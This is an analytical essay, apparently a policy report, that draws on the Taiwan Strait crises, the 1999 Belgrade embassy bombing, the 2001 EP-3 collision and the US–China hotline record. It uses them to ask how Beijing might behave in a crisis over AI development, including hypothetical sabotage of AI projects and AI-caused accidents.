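| January–February 1996 | Masses more than 100,000 troops in Fujian | Warns China not to provoke a crisis |
| March 7 | Fires three missiles toward waters near Taiwan's two largest ports | Warns a visiting Chinese official that same evening |
| March 9–10 | Announces air and naval exercises with live ammunition | Orders two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan |
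| March 13 | Fires a fourth missile | Keeps the carriers on their way |
| March 18–25 | Schedules joint exercises within ten nautical miles of islands held by Taiwan | Takes no further military step |

Tensions eased briefly in the autumn of 1995. China had been demanding a new joint communiqué on Taiwan, which Washington refused even to discuss. In late September Beijing stopped pressing the demand, suspended its nuclear cooperation with Iran and accepted an informal meeting between Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin. American officials thought the matter was closed, but Ross finds that Chinese leaders had only shelved it until they had more leverage. They wanted calm relations with Washington while they pressured Taiwan before its December legislative election. The November exercise began three weeks after the presidents met.

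Both sides also misjudged how the other would interpret their restraint. Clinton's advisers kept quiet in 1995 because they thought Beijing was the offended party and needed to vent its anger. Chinese leaders concluded from the silence that their message had not got through and that the next exercise had to be more provocative. In December the *Nimitz* became the first American carrier to pass through the Taiwan Strait since 1979. According to Ross, it was only avoiding bad weather, and American officials believed Beijing had not noticed. Taiwan revealed the passage to the press in January, presenting it as a show of support.

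Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu arrived in Washington for previously arranged talks on March 7, 1996, the same day, Washington time, that China launched the missiles. Over dinner, Defense Secretary William Perry told him that the tests were reckless and that the United States had more than enough military power to protect its interests in the region. National Security Adviser Anthony Lake told him that the exercises threatened vital American interests. Liu and other Chinese diplomats assured the Americans that China did not intend to attack Taiwan. The visit let each government hear directly what the other was planning, though it did not stop the exercises.

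Perry first proposed sending a carrier group through the strait. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, preferred to keep the ships farther from China's coastal weapons, so the *Independence* group went to waters east of Taiwan. The *Nimitz* group had orders to sail slowly from the Persian Gulf and never came near the island. Ross reports that Chinese leaders noticed its slow pace.

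China also made its exercises easier to wait out by announcing where each would take place and when it would end. Taiwan reelected Lee on March 23. The last exercise was due to finish two days later, so Beijing could end it without appearing to retreat.

### Did the carriers stop China?

Many Americans remember March 1996 as a clear success for deterrence, in which China escalated while Washington did little, then stopped after two carrier groups set out. The best evidence for this view is in one of Ross's footnotes. Robert Suettinger, who handled Asia at the National Security Council, told Ross that China had apparently skipped two planned missile tests into a zone east of Taiwan, which would have required firing directly over the island. According to the footnote, Chinese leaders may have felt that the earlier tests had achieved their purpose, or the carriers may have made them more cautious.

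*Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises* gives nearly the opposite account. In this version, Beijing stood firm, completed its scheduled missile tests and exercises, and made the United States newly aware of how sensitive Taiwan was, after which the US Navy quietly left. If Suettinger was right about the missing tests, China did not complete everything it had scheduled.

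Ross thinks both governments succeeded because they had different goals. China wanted changes in policy, while the United States wanted to protect its reputation for defending its partners. This account fits the dates better than the popular American one, since China fired another missile after the carriers received their orders and then announced a further exercise. The carriers cannot have prevented an invasion, because American officials were already confident that none was coming. At most, they stopped two missile tests and discouraged a bolder attempt later. Ross reports that many Chinese leaders had not expected the carriers and were afterward much less uncertain about whether the United States would intervene.

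China got some of what it wanted. Washington put tighter limits on visits by Taiwanese leaders, and in 1998 Clinton became the first president to say publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan. This had long been American policy in private, so saying it publicly was a real but small concession. The pressure worked less well on Taiwan. Lee became more careful for a while, then in 1999 described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations. Meanwhile, the Pentagon made planning for a war with China a priority.

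The crisis affected Chinese military spending for much longer. The Quincy Institute says it helped lay the groundwork for the buildup of the following decades. China's defense budget was already growing before 1995, but inflation had offset much of the increase. The Pentagon later estimated that the announced budget grew by more than 10 percent a year after inflation from 1996 to 2008. The carriers were only part of the reason, since economic growth paid for the buildup and the American victory over Iraq in 1991 had already shown Chinese generals how far behind they were. But the carriers did influence what China bought. The naval scholar James Holmes describes how China then built weapons that can threaten American ships in the region, partly to signal how much it cares about Taiwan. A Chinese government that had to halt an AI project under threat might likewise spend the next decade making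 its projects harder to sabotage.

### The Pelosi visit, August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on August 2, 2022. No American politician of her rank had visited for 25 years. Xi had warned President Biden in a phone call days earlier that those who play with fire get burned. The Biden administration replied that Congress was independent and that American policy had not changed. Beijing could no longer prevent the visit, so its response was meant to punish it and discourage others.

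China began joint air and sea exercises that same evening, according to *Sounding the Bugle* (2026), a study of the drills by India's Takshashila Institution. It also declared six zones around Taiwan closed to ships and aircraft for live fire from August 4 to 7. Mazarr's *U.S.–China Relations in the Tank* (2022) recounts that China fired missiles over Taiwan and into waters where Japan has exclusive economic rights. In 1996, China had apparently held back from firing over the island.

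On August 5 Beijing also cancelled talks between Chinese and American theater commanders, the two countries' regular defense policy talks, and their military meetings on safety at sea. It suspended talks with Washington on climate change and cooperation on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs. American defense officials who called their Chinese counterparts that week got no answer. The safety meetings were meant to prevent collisions, which become more likely when many warships crowd into a small area, so Beijing was punishing Washington by making an accident harder to manage.

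The exercises ran past their announced end until August 10, when the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which covers Taiwan, declared its tasks complete and said it would now patrol the strait regularly. Washington made it easier for China to wind down by delaying a routine intercontinental missile test, but it also kept a carrier in the region and sent two cruisers through the strait at the end of the month. Xi and Biden agreed to restart climate talks when they met in November, but regular military dialogue resumed only after they met again a year later. The diplomatic punishment therefore lasted far longer than the live fire, which had ended in less than a week.

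### Less warning, closer to Taiwan

China has held large exercises around Taiwan every year since. Jiang Chenglong's *Timeline* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, links several to actions that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, or the US government had just taken.

| Exercise | Trigger | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | About two days before live fire; other drills began that evening |
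| April 2023, Joint Sword | Taiwan's president met the speaker of the US House | Announced as it began |
| May 2024, Joint Sword-2024A | Lai's inauguration | Announced as it began |
| October 2024, Joint Sword-2024B | Lai's National Day speech | Announced as it began |
| April 2025, Strait Thunder-2025A | Lai called the mainland a hostile external force | Announced as it began |
| December 2025, Justice Mission 2025 | US arms package worth $11 billion | Under an hour for the first drills, one day for live fire |
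| November 2026, unnamed | None given | Never announced |

In 1996 Beijing announced its missile tests four days ahead. Warning times have shortened since then, but most of the change had happened by 2023. The Taipei Times (2026) called Justice Mission 2025 unusual for its "cold start", in which China announced the exercise one day and began live fire the next, and contrasted it with earlier drills that followed longer political signaling. CSIS, a Washington think tank, had already noted that Joint Sword-2024B, which lasted about 13 hours, came without advance notice, as had some earlier drills. Justice Mission 2025, held in December, was new in how little notice China gave for a large live-fire exercise.

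Xinhua, the state news agency, announced the exercise at 7:31 a.m. on December 29, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. Operations reportedly began within the hour (The Aviationist, 2025). The first notice closed five zones for live fire the next day. China added two more later on December 29 and then an eighth, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University. Airlines and shipping companies had less than a day to avoid an area that was still growing.

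The exercises have also come to look more like the start of a real operation. *China Stages Record Drills Designed to Encircle Taiwan* (Cash, Lee and Lee, 2025) reported that Justice Mission was the most extensive exercise up to then and included practice blockading Taiwan's main ports. Some munitions landed closer to the main island than ever before, according to the Human Security Centre, a London think tank. However, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) points out that no Chinese carriers took part, which suggests that the PLA was practicing only part of a blockade.

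Actions that China first took in one crisis have tended to become routine by the next. Both air forces long treated the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the strait, as a limit, though Chinese aircraft crossed it repeatedly during the 1999 dispute. Chinese aircraft have crossed it routinely since August 2022. In the May 2024 exercise, about 82 crossed it, and some flew near the edge of the zone that extends 24 nautical miles from Taiwan's coast, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Tracker of China's military exercises around Taiwan*. Taiwanese officials said in June 2026 that China's constant air and naval operations would leave their forces less time to respond in a crisis (Chung, 2026, *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) saw a push to make a wider range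 of operations routine, including coast guard activity east of Taiwan and joint air patrols with Russia.

In early November 2026 China sent out a large fleet without announcing it. A senior Taiwanese security official counted more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels at one point, more than during Justice Mission, and said they had simulated attacks on cities (Lee and Blanchard, 2026, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*). The official compared China to a bank robber who points a gun through a coat pocket, frightening the teller without anyone setting off the alarm. Beijing described its carrier's role as routine. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, doubts it was a single exercise and thinks several operations probably overlapped.

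If Yang is right, Taipei may have mistaken a crowded training schedule for a threat. If the Taiwanese official is right, Beijing was making a threat it could later deny. China published no zones, purpose or end date, so foreign governments had little to go on besides the ships. But Xi's major speech on Taiwan on November 12 was reassuring, because it urged peaceful unification and did not mention force. China has usually issued high-level warnings before a major war, and it was not doing so then.

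### Could the same limits work for AI?

The Taiwan record supports the assumption that China carries out its threats but limits its actions. Some of that restraint came from weakness, however. Perry said in 1996 that China could not invade Taiwan, and Gunness and Saunders note that this made it easier for American analysts to agree that China was making a show of force. Gunness and Saunders expect warnings in a future crisis to be later and more ambiguous, because the PLA can now do much more. The exercises of 2022 and 2025 are better evidence of restraint than the older crises, since a far stronger PLA still held back from a blockade or an attack.

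Those limits also depended on the sea. Missiles could land in empty water and frighten people without killing anyone, and ships could stay outside an announced zone until the announced end date. Chinese hackers who slowed an American AI training run would do damage from the start. They could hardly announce which data centers they would spare and when, as China did in 1958 when it limited its shelling to odd-numbered days.

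The evidence that China backs down is weaker. Zhou offered talks in 1955, Mao limited shelling to alternate days in 1958, and the PLA declared its own exercises finished in 1996 and 2022. The United States helped by pausing its escorts or keeping its ships at a distance. China never had to give up its claim to Taiwan or let anyone check that it had stopped. Its one clear retreat under American pressure, in the autumn of 1995, lasted about seven weeks.

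If China were the saboteur in an AI crisis, it could end the crisis in the same way, by deciding that it had made its point. Beijing would find it much harder to halt its own AI project. Each Taiwan crisis ended because both governments left the main dispute for later, but a training run continues unless somebody stops it, and MAIM calls for inspectors to confirm that no dangerous project is under way. Chinese leaders could not easily present the admission of foreign inspectors as the planned end of an exercise.

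## What does Beijing do after an accident?

In the Taiwan crises, Chinese leaders mostly knew what their own forces were about to do, but they later had to respond to two accidents. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in April 2001 an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. Both times Beijing publicly blamed the United States within a day, before anyone could have investigated properly, and then stood by the accusation. But it did not respond with force, and it settled both disputes in terms each government could interpret in its own way. The two cases cast doubt on the assumption that Beijing can tell an accident from an attack, or at least that it will publicly call an accident an accident. They also suggest that a mistaken public accusation need not lead to fighting.

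### The Belgrade embassy, 1999

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo, a province where many people wanted independence. China opposed the war. In *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a report for Congress, Dumbaugh (2000) notes that the Chinese press compared Kosovo to Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Around midnight on May 7, Belgrade time, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 other people.

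The Chinese government condemned the attack within hours, and its ambassador read the statement to an emergency session of the Security Council. According to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999), the statement said that NATO had "flagrantly attacked" the embassy with three missiles from different angles. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) instead describes five bombs, still from different angles, even though it also reports the American finding that a single plane dropped them all.

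Washington called the bombing an error from the first day but did not explain it in full until June, when Undersecretary of State Thomas Pickering went to Beijing. The Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) contains the text of his explanation. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, about 300 meters away. An American intelligence officer had the agency's street address but no map that showed the building. The officer took the street numbers of three known buildings about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines across a map, and assumed that the numbers on the agency's street followed the same sequence. They followed a different one, so the officer mistook the embassy's location for the agency's.

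The checks then also failed. American databases of places not to bomb still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Because the databases drew on one another, comparing them could not reveal the mistake. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the procurement agency, but after a series of missed phone calls, those doubts never reached senior commanders.

Chinese officials gave five objections to this account. The most persuasive was that the United States must have known where the embassy was. Pickering had conceded that the address was in the phone book and that many American and other NATO diplomats must have visited. People in China were being asked to believe that a military able to send a bomber from Missouri to hit one building in Belgrade had failed to check a publicly listed address. The American explanation had also changed. Defense Secretary William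 Cohen had blamed outdated maps three days after the bombing, but Pickering now said that a map error was only part of the cause and admitted that early American statements had been "confused and contradictory". Reports also revealed that the CIA had picked the target, the only one it chose in the 78-day campaign.

State newspapers called the bombing a deliberate punishment for China's opposition to the war, and the government did not publicize any American apology until May 11. By then tens of thousands of people had protested outside the missions of the United States and other NATO countries in Beijing and five other cities. Demonstrators trapped the American ambassador, James Sasser, in his embassy for several days, and a fire badly damaged the consul general's residence in Chengdu. Hu Jintao, then vice president, said on television on May 9 that the government firmly supported lawful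 protests, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. The anger was probably real, as Beijing insisted, and officials had probably also partly organized the crowds, as some Western reporters thought.

President Clinton tried several times to telephone Jiang Zemin, but Chinese officials turned him away until May 14, when Jiang took his call. By then a special plane had brought home the victims' ashes, and Jiang had told a rally on May 13 that China was "not to be bullied". The order suggests that he wanted to address his own public before he accepted an American apology, although neither of the ministry's accounts explains the delay.

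On May 10 Beijing suspended high-level military contacts, consultations on arms control and weapons proliferation, and the two countries' human rights dialogue. It later stopped American warships from visiting Hong Kong and left its talks on joining the World Trade Organization on hold. Washington probably valued the suspended dialogues more than Beijing did, but the delay over trade also hurt China.

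The two governments agreed on payments within eight months. In July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. Dumbaugh explains that Washington called this a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability, while the Chinese ministry called it compensation. In December Washington agreed to seek $28 million from Congress for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. Neither of the Chinese ministry's accounts mentions China's payment.

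The United States and China never agreed on the cause of the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2000 the CIA reportedly fired one officer and reprimanded six managers. China again rejected the American explanation and repeated its demand that Washington punish those responsible.

### The collision off Hainan, 2001

The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) gives a day-by-day account of the second accident. On the morning of April 1, a US Navy EP-3, a slow propeller plane that collects electronic signals, was on a routine mission about 65 miles southeast of Hainan with 24 people aboard. Two Chinese F-8 fighters intercepted it. At 9:07 one of them collided with the EP-3, broke up and fell into the sea, killing its pilot, Wang Wei. The EP-3 plunged at least 5,000 feet before its pilot regained control. He landed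 26 minutes after the collision at Lingshui, a Chinese naval air base on Hainan, without permission from the ground, though the crew said they had sent distress calls.

The Americans said the EP-3 was flying straight and level on autopilot when Wang hit it on his third close pass. The other Chinese pilot, Zhao Yu, said the two fighters were flying parallel to the EP-3, about 400 meters away, when it suddenly swerved into Wang. The Congressional Research Service works for Congress, but it has good reasons to doubt the Chinese version. A fighter at that distance could easily have avoided such a slow plane, and Wang had come within ten feet of American aircraft before. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later showed a video from January in which the same fighter flew about 20 feet from an American plane and struggled to hold its speed. The video makes the American account much easier to believe,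 though it does not show the collision.

American diplomats asked for a meeting that morning, a Sunday. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, then a State Department official responsible for East Asia, recalls that nobody at the foreign ministry was available. The Americans later heard that most of China's leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Zhou Wenzhong, a senior ministry official, met Ambassador Joseph Prueher at 7 p.m.

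This wait became a standard example of Chinese silence in later accounts. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) says the ministry took 12 hours to answer the ambassador's call. Johnson also remembers almost 12 hours, but if the meeting began at 7 p.m., it started about ten hours after the collision. Some of the delay may have occurred because it was a Sunday and the ministry had no round-the-clock operations center.

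Michael Green, who worked on Asia for President Bush's National Security Council, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang and failed. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said two weeks after the collision that early high-level calls had not worked and that it was sometimes hard "to get the Chinese to answer the phone". This supports Green's general point, but the figure of 12 is less well supported because Green was recalling it 22 years later and neither the congressional chronology nor Johnson mentions it.

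In the first American public statement, a spokesman for the US Pacific Command said "we don't know what caused the incident", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *More angst between China, US*. China's first statement (reproduced in Scoop's *Chinese Fighter Bumped by U.S. Military Scout*, 2001) came about 13 hours after the collision and said that the American plane had suddenly turned toward the Chinese jets. About five hours later Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said the fighter had bumped into the EP-3 and accused Chinese pilots of increasingly unsafe flying. So both governments had taken a position before American officials could question the crew.

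The foreign ministry promised the Americans access to the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan refused it. General Neal Sealock, the American defense attaché, finally saw the crew around midnight on April 3. Johnson concluded that the foreign ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the military. Still, the delay was within the limits of a consular agreement between the two countries, which gave China four days to report a detention and two more to allow a visit.

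### Six drafts of a letter

Tang Jiaxuan, China's foreign minister during the incident, recalls in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009) that he told Prueher on April 4 that the United States had to take full responsibility and stop its surveillance flights, and that the crew could not leave until it apologized. This was compellence with 24 detained people as leverage, although Tang objects to the word "hostages". The White House replied that the United States had done nothing wrong.

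Jiang left that day for a tour of Latin America after putting Hu Jintao in charge. Johnson remembers that the process then virtually stopped until Jiang came home, apparently on April 9. That is hard to reconcile with the other records. The Congressional Research Service says that Jiang was not due back until April 17, and Tang counts 11 rounds of talks between April 5 and 10. The work clearly continued without Jiang in Beijing, whether or not he had to approve the result. By Tang's account, the Americans submitted six drafts:

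| Draft | What it offered | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 5, evening | "Concern" over the lost pilot | Rejected it |
| April 6, morning | Regret to Wang's family and friends, but no apology for the accident | Sent it back |
| April 6, evening | Improved wording, which the Americans called final and said Bush had approved | Demanded changes |
| April 7, noon | More of what China wanted, but with a deadline of May 7 for removing the plane | Sent it back |
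| April 8, evening | "Very sorry", thanks for the crew's treatment and no deadline | Found it basically acceptable |
| Final draft | Small changes of wording at American request | Accepted it |

Prueher (2001) used "very sorry" twice in *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, once for the loss that Wang's family and the Chinese people had suffered, and once because the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without "verbal clearance". He wrote that the full picture was still unclear, and he did not admit that the Americans had caused the collision. He also agreed to a meeting on April 18, at which China intended to raise the surveillance flights.

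Beijing had been demanding *daoqian*, a formal apology. The Chinese version of the letter translated "very sorry" as *qianyi*, which can mean either regret or apology. Tang calls the document a letter of apology for the collision itself, which the English text does not support. Secretary of State Colin Powell called it "the letter of two sorries" and had said on television three days earlier that expressing sorrow was not an apology. Beijing did not hide the English original, which the state-run *China Daily* printed in full. It needed a Chinese text it could present at home as an apology, and Washington had to be able to defend the English one to Congress.

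China said it was releasing the crew for humanitarian reasons, and they flew out on April 12 after 11 days in detention. After the American military resumed surveillance flights on May 7, Beijing refused to let technicians repair the EP-3 and fly it home. According to Tang, flying it out whole would have suggested that nothing had happened. American technicians had to cut the plane into pieces, and a chartered Russian cargo plane took the last pieces away on July 3.

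*Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won't Stop A War* (Passey 2024) says that an American apology and compensation secured the release of the plane and crew. Whether there was an apology depends partly on which language one reads, but the claim about compensation is wrong. China billed the United States about $1 million on June 30. The Pentagon offered $34,567 in August, after China had released both the plane and crew, and China rejected the offer.

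### How the first version became hard to withdraw

Beijing's account of the collision could only have come from the military. Beijing said that the EP-3 had veered into Wang's fighter, and later that the crew had landed without asking permission although their radio still worked. Mulvenon's *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* traces how this story probably reached China's leaders. Officers at Lingshui would have questioned Zhao and looked at data from the ground radars that guide Chinese fighters. Their report would then have gone up through several military headquarters to the Central Military Commission, and civilians might not have seen it until it reached the Politburo Standing Committee. At each level, officers had reasons to make the PLA look good.

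Mulvenon infers much of this route from how the PLA normally works, and thinks it may be impossible to know whether the PLA lied. Even if the civilian leaders doubted the report, they would have had trouble challenging it, because they had no independent evidence and would have been accusing the PLA of deceiving the party. Jiang probably also wanted the generals' support, because he hoped to remain chairman of the Central Military Commission after the party congress in 2002.

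Each public statement then made it harder for Beijing to change its position. Tang was in France on April 1 when China's ambassador there told him what Beijing believed had happened. The next day, before returning to China, he told reporters in Paris that the United States was entirely responsible. Jiang said the same on April 3. By Tang's count, more than 100,000 people searched for Wang, and on April 14 the navy declared him a revolutionary martyr. After that, Beijing could hardly say that Wang had caused his own death by flying too close.

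The Congressional Research Service considers another explanation, in which China's leaders knew more than they admitted. Washington had formally protested about dangerous interceptions in December 2000, so China's leaders may have suspected that their own pilot was at fault and accused the Americans to preempt public anger. Both explanations could be true, since the civilian leaders may have found the PLA's story convenient as well as difficult to check. There is less evidence that public anger forced the government to take a hard line. The government did so before the public knew about the collision, and this time it censored inflammatory comments online and there were no violent demonstrations.

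Senior officials in Washington also receive bad information. The Quincy Institute sees officials who withhold bad news as a danger in both governments, and in 1999 American commanders never heard about the intelligence officer's doubts. But the United States later published a detailed account of its mistakes over Belgrade, while China has done nothing comparable for the EP-3. The two countries still tell very different stories about the collision, according to CPTV's *25 years ago today, a mid-air collision sparked an 11-day U.S.-China standoff* (2026).

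### China's case against the flights

China's broader argument was about why the two planes were so close together. Tang writes that American surveillance flights became more frequent in the second half of 2000 and came closer to China's coast, despite repeated Chinese protests. Some American evidence supports this. The Congressional Research Service cites a newspaper report of four or five flights a week, about 50 miles offshore. It also quotes Kurt Campbell, who had recently left the Pentagon's Asia office, writing that the United States had increased the flights. Tang adds that China had never spied along America's coasts.

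Yang Jiechi, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, made the argument on CNN with an analogy. A gang keeps hanging around outside a family's house, and someone goes out to see what is going on. One of the family's cars is wrecked and its driver goes missing. Yang said the family has a right to investigate and deserves at least an apology.

China's legal argument is weaker. The collision happened over China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a country controls fishing and other resources. Foreign aircraft have a right to fly there. China did not deny this, but argued that spying abuses that right. American officials replied that China itself flew reconnaissance missions in international airspace.

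More surveillance flights meant more interceptions and so more chances for an accident, but they do not explain why Chinese pilots flew so close. Rumsfeld counted 44 interceptions in the months before the collision, including six within 30 feet and two within ten. The Pentagon said the aggressive ones took place off southern China, not its east coast. This suggests that the pilots on Hainan, or Wang in particular, were taking risks the job did not require. China's leaders had known about the problem since at least the American protest in December.

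### If the accident involved AI

In both cases Beijing assigned blame first, argued about the facts later, and settled the dispute with ambiguous wording. It did this both when the United States was clearly at fault and when the evidence pointed to a Chinese pilot. An early accusation from Beijing is therefore poor evidence of who caused an accident, and it may not even show what Chinese leaders believe. According to Mulvenon, Jiang compared the apology he wanted during the EP-3 dispute to what people say when they bump into each other in the street, which suggests he may not have seen the incident as an attack.

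Suppose an American company's AI agent shut down a Chinese port's computers by mistake. Beijing's response to the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade suggests that it would condemn the United States within hours and suspend some talks, and that an apology might not reach the Chinese public for days. American officials would want to explain quickly and might then have to correct their explanation, as they did after the bombing. Even a correct explanation would be hard to prove. Pickering could bring maps and satellite photographs to Beijing, but an AI company might have to hand over its records and perhaps the model itself. The company would resist, much as Washington did in 2001 when it insisted that nobody board the EP-3.

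If a Chinese AI system did the damage abroad, the EP-3 case would be the better guide. The first report would come from the company or military unit that ran the system, and that organization would have the most to hide. Senior officials might repeat its story before any independent engineer had examined the evidence. China took about 13 hours to publish its version in 2001, and less time in 1999. Technical facts from abroad would be most useful before the first public statement, while Beijing could still change its mind without embarrassment.

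Ambiguous wording could still help afterward. The 2001 letter expressed sorrow for a death without saying who had caused it, and a government could do the same for a damaged port or hospital. But the bombs had fallen and the EP-3 had landed before diplomats argued over the wording. An AI system still spreading through computer networks could do much more harm while diplomats spent a week drafting a letter.

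After the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Chinese newspapers had to guess at a motive. Under MAIM they would not have to guess, because Washington would already have threatened to sabotage dangerous Chinese AI projects.

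## How have the hotlines with China performed?

The American and Chinese presidents have had a secure phone line since 1998, and the two defense ministries since 2008. Chinese staff answer test calls and holiday greetings on the defense line, but in a crisis Chinese officials have often been slow or unwilling to talk. The main exception came in late 2020, when Beijing feared an American attack and the top American general called to say that none was coming. This record gives little support to the assumption that Beijing talks quickly when asked, but it is more mixed than American complaints suggest. In one well-known case the two militaries talked a day later, and in another nobody seems to have tried the hotline.

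### The links

According to Freeman and McFarland, the two governments began negotiating the presidential line after the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis. Several later agreements also followed disputes, as each side tried to repair relations.

| Year | Link | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
| 1998 | Presidential phone link | Quick, secure calls between the two leaders |
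| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Calls between senior defense officials, with video added in 2015 |
| 2014 | Notification memorandum | Advance notice of major military activities |
| 2014 | Rules of behavior memorandum | Safe conduct when ships or aircraft meet |
| 2016 | Cybercrime hotline | Contact on cybercrime and related issues |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Talks on how the militaries should communicate in a crisis |

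Only the presidential line, the Defense Telephone Link and the cybercrime hotline can be used for urgent calls. The other arrangements are meetings and nonbinding promises, although the two militaries agreed that they could send the notices promised in 2014 over the Defense Telephone Link.

China has given advance notice at least sometimes. In September 2024 it told the United States beforehand that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon called this a step in the right direction. But officials can agree on the wording of such a notice days ahead, which they cannot do for an accident.

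The cybercrime hotline is the closest existing match to a channel for AI incidents in subject matter. It grew out of a 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi, and officials could use it when one country's request for help with an investigation got stuck. Neither government has published enough about it to show how well it works.

### Placing a call

The Defense Telephone Link is a procedure for arranging a conversation between top officials. According to Knickmeyer (2023), in the Associated Press report *'It just rang'*, one government asks the other for a call or videoconference, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. If it agrees, the officials talk over an encrypted line. The agreement does not prevent them from talking immediately.

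David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told Knickmeyer that Chinese staff answered when the Americans tested it, and thanked them when they called with holiday greetings. If the Americans raised anything more sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and call back, and then nothing happened. So the link works, but the staff who answer it have no authority to discuss anything important.

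A staff member who promises to check has still received the message, so an American warning might reach senior Chinese officers even if nobody replied. But Washington would not know whether the warning had reached them.

### What happened when someone called

The best-documented attempts since 2008 are:

| Incident | Who called whom | Line | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Impeccable*, March 2009 | US officials called the Chinese military | Military phone line, probably the Defense Telephone Link | About 24 hours | No answer at first, then talks |
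| Seized drone, December 2016 | A US ship called a Chinese ship | Radio; the defense link was apparently not tried | None | China acknowledged the request and kept the drone for five days |
| Fear of an American attack, October 2020 | Gen. Milley called Gen. Li | Defense Telephone Link | Not known | They talked |
| Follow-up call, January 2021 | The Chinese asked for a call with Milley | Not specified | Eight days | They talked |
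| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Austin and Milley called their counterparts | Not specified | Months | No answer |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Austin called Defense Minister Wei | Defense Telephone Link | None | China refused the call |

The *Impeccable* was an unarmed US Navy ship that used towed sonar to track submarines. On March 8, 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded it about 75 miles south of Hainan and demanded that it leave. Beijing said the ship was operating illegally in China's exclusive economic zone. When the US called the hotline, "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy, told Knickmeyer. The two militaries spoke roughly a day later.

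Haenle (2021), who was on the National Security Council staff, says in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore* that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the same incident. Both accounts can be right. Talking a day later could help settle the dispute, but it could not have prevented a collision when Chinese ships came within about 25 feet of the *Impeccable*.

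In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an underwater drone that an American survey ship was about to recover off the Philippines. The Chinese crew acknowledged radio requests to return it but then ignored them, according to Freeman and McFarland. China's defense ministry said its sailors had retrieved an unidentified device to protect passing ships. China returned the drone after the two governments discussed the matter through other channels. Freeman and McFarland think nobody used the Defense Telephone Link, so the incident is poor evidence of how Chinese officials treat hotline calls. It does show that a message delivered immediately may achieve nothing.

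In the fall of 2020 Chinese officials worried that President Trump might provoke a military crisis with China before the election. Participants in unofficial talks between the two countries passed this concern to the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the defense link to reassure his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Milley told a Senate committee in 2021 that they spoke on October 30. He also said the Chinese asked on December 31 for another call, which took place on January 8, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol.

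These calls are the best evidence that the defense link can calm a dangerous misunderstanding. But Beijing was the worried party in October, and Milley was calling with good news. An official reporting an AI accident would usually have bad news, possibly about something that was their own country's fault.

Milley had less success during Pelosi's visit in August 2022, when neither he nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach a Chinese counterpart. Austin met Defense Minister Wei Fenghe in Cambodia that November, after Biden and Xi had met. The top uniformed officers did not talk until December 2023, when General CQ Brown, Milley's successor, held a video call with General Liu Zhenli. Breaking Defense described the call as the formal end of the standoff. American officers lost that contact too when Beijing removed Liu in August 2026.

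China's plainest refusal of a hotline call came in February 2023. On February 4, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, while Beijing said it was for weather research. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to Defense Minister Wei Fenghe, who declined. Five days later, the Chinese ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and had "seriously violated international norms", as quoted in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. According to Freeman and McFarland, American officials had understood that the hotline existed for this kind of event.

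Better staffing could help if Chinese officials were slow to answer, but not if they refused to. A duty officer with permission to talk might have shortened the wait in 2009. In 2023, the defense minister knew about the request and turned it down. The silence in 2022 is harder to classify, but it was probably a refusal, because Beijing was publicly cancelling other military talks that same week. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 2023 that China closed and reopened its channels to show how pleased or displeased it was with Washington.

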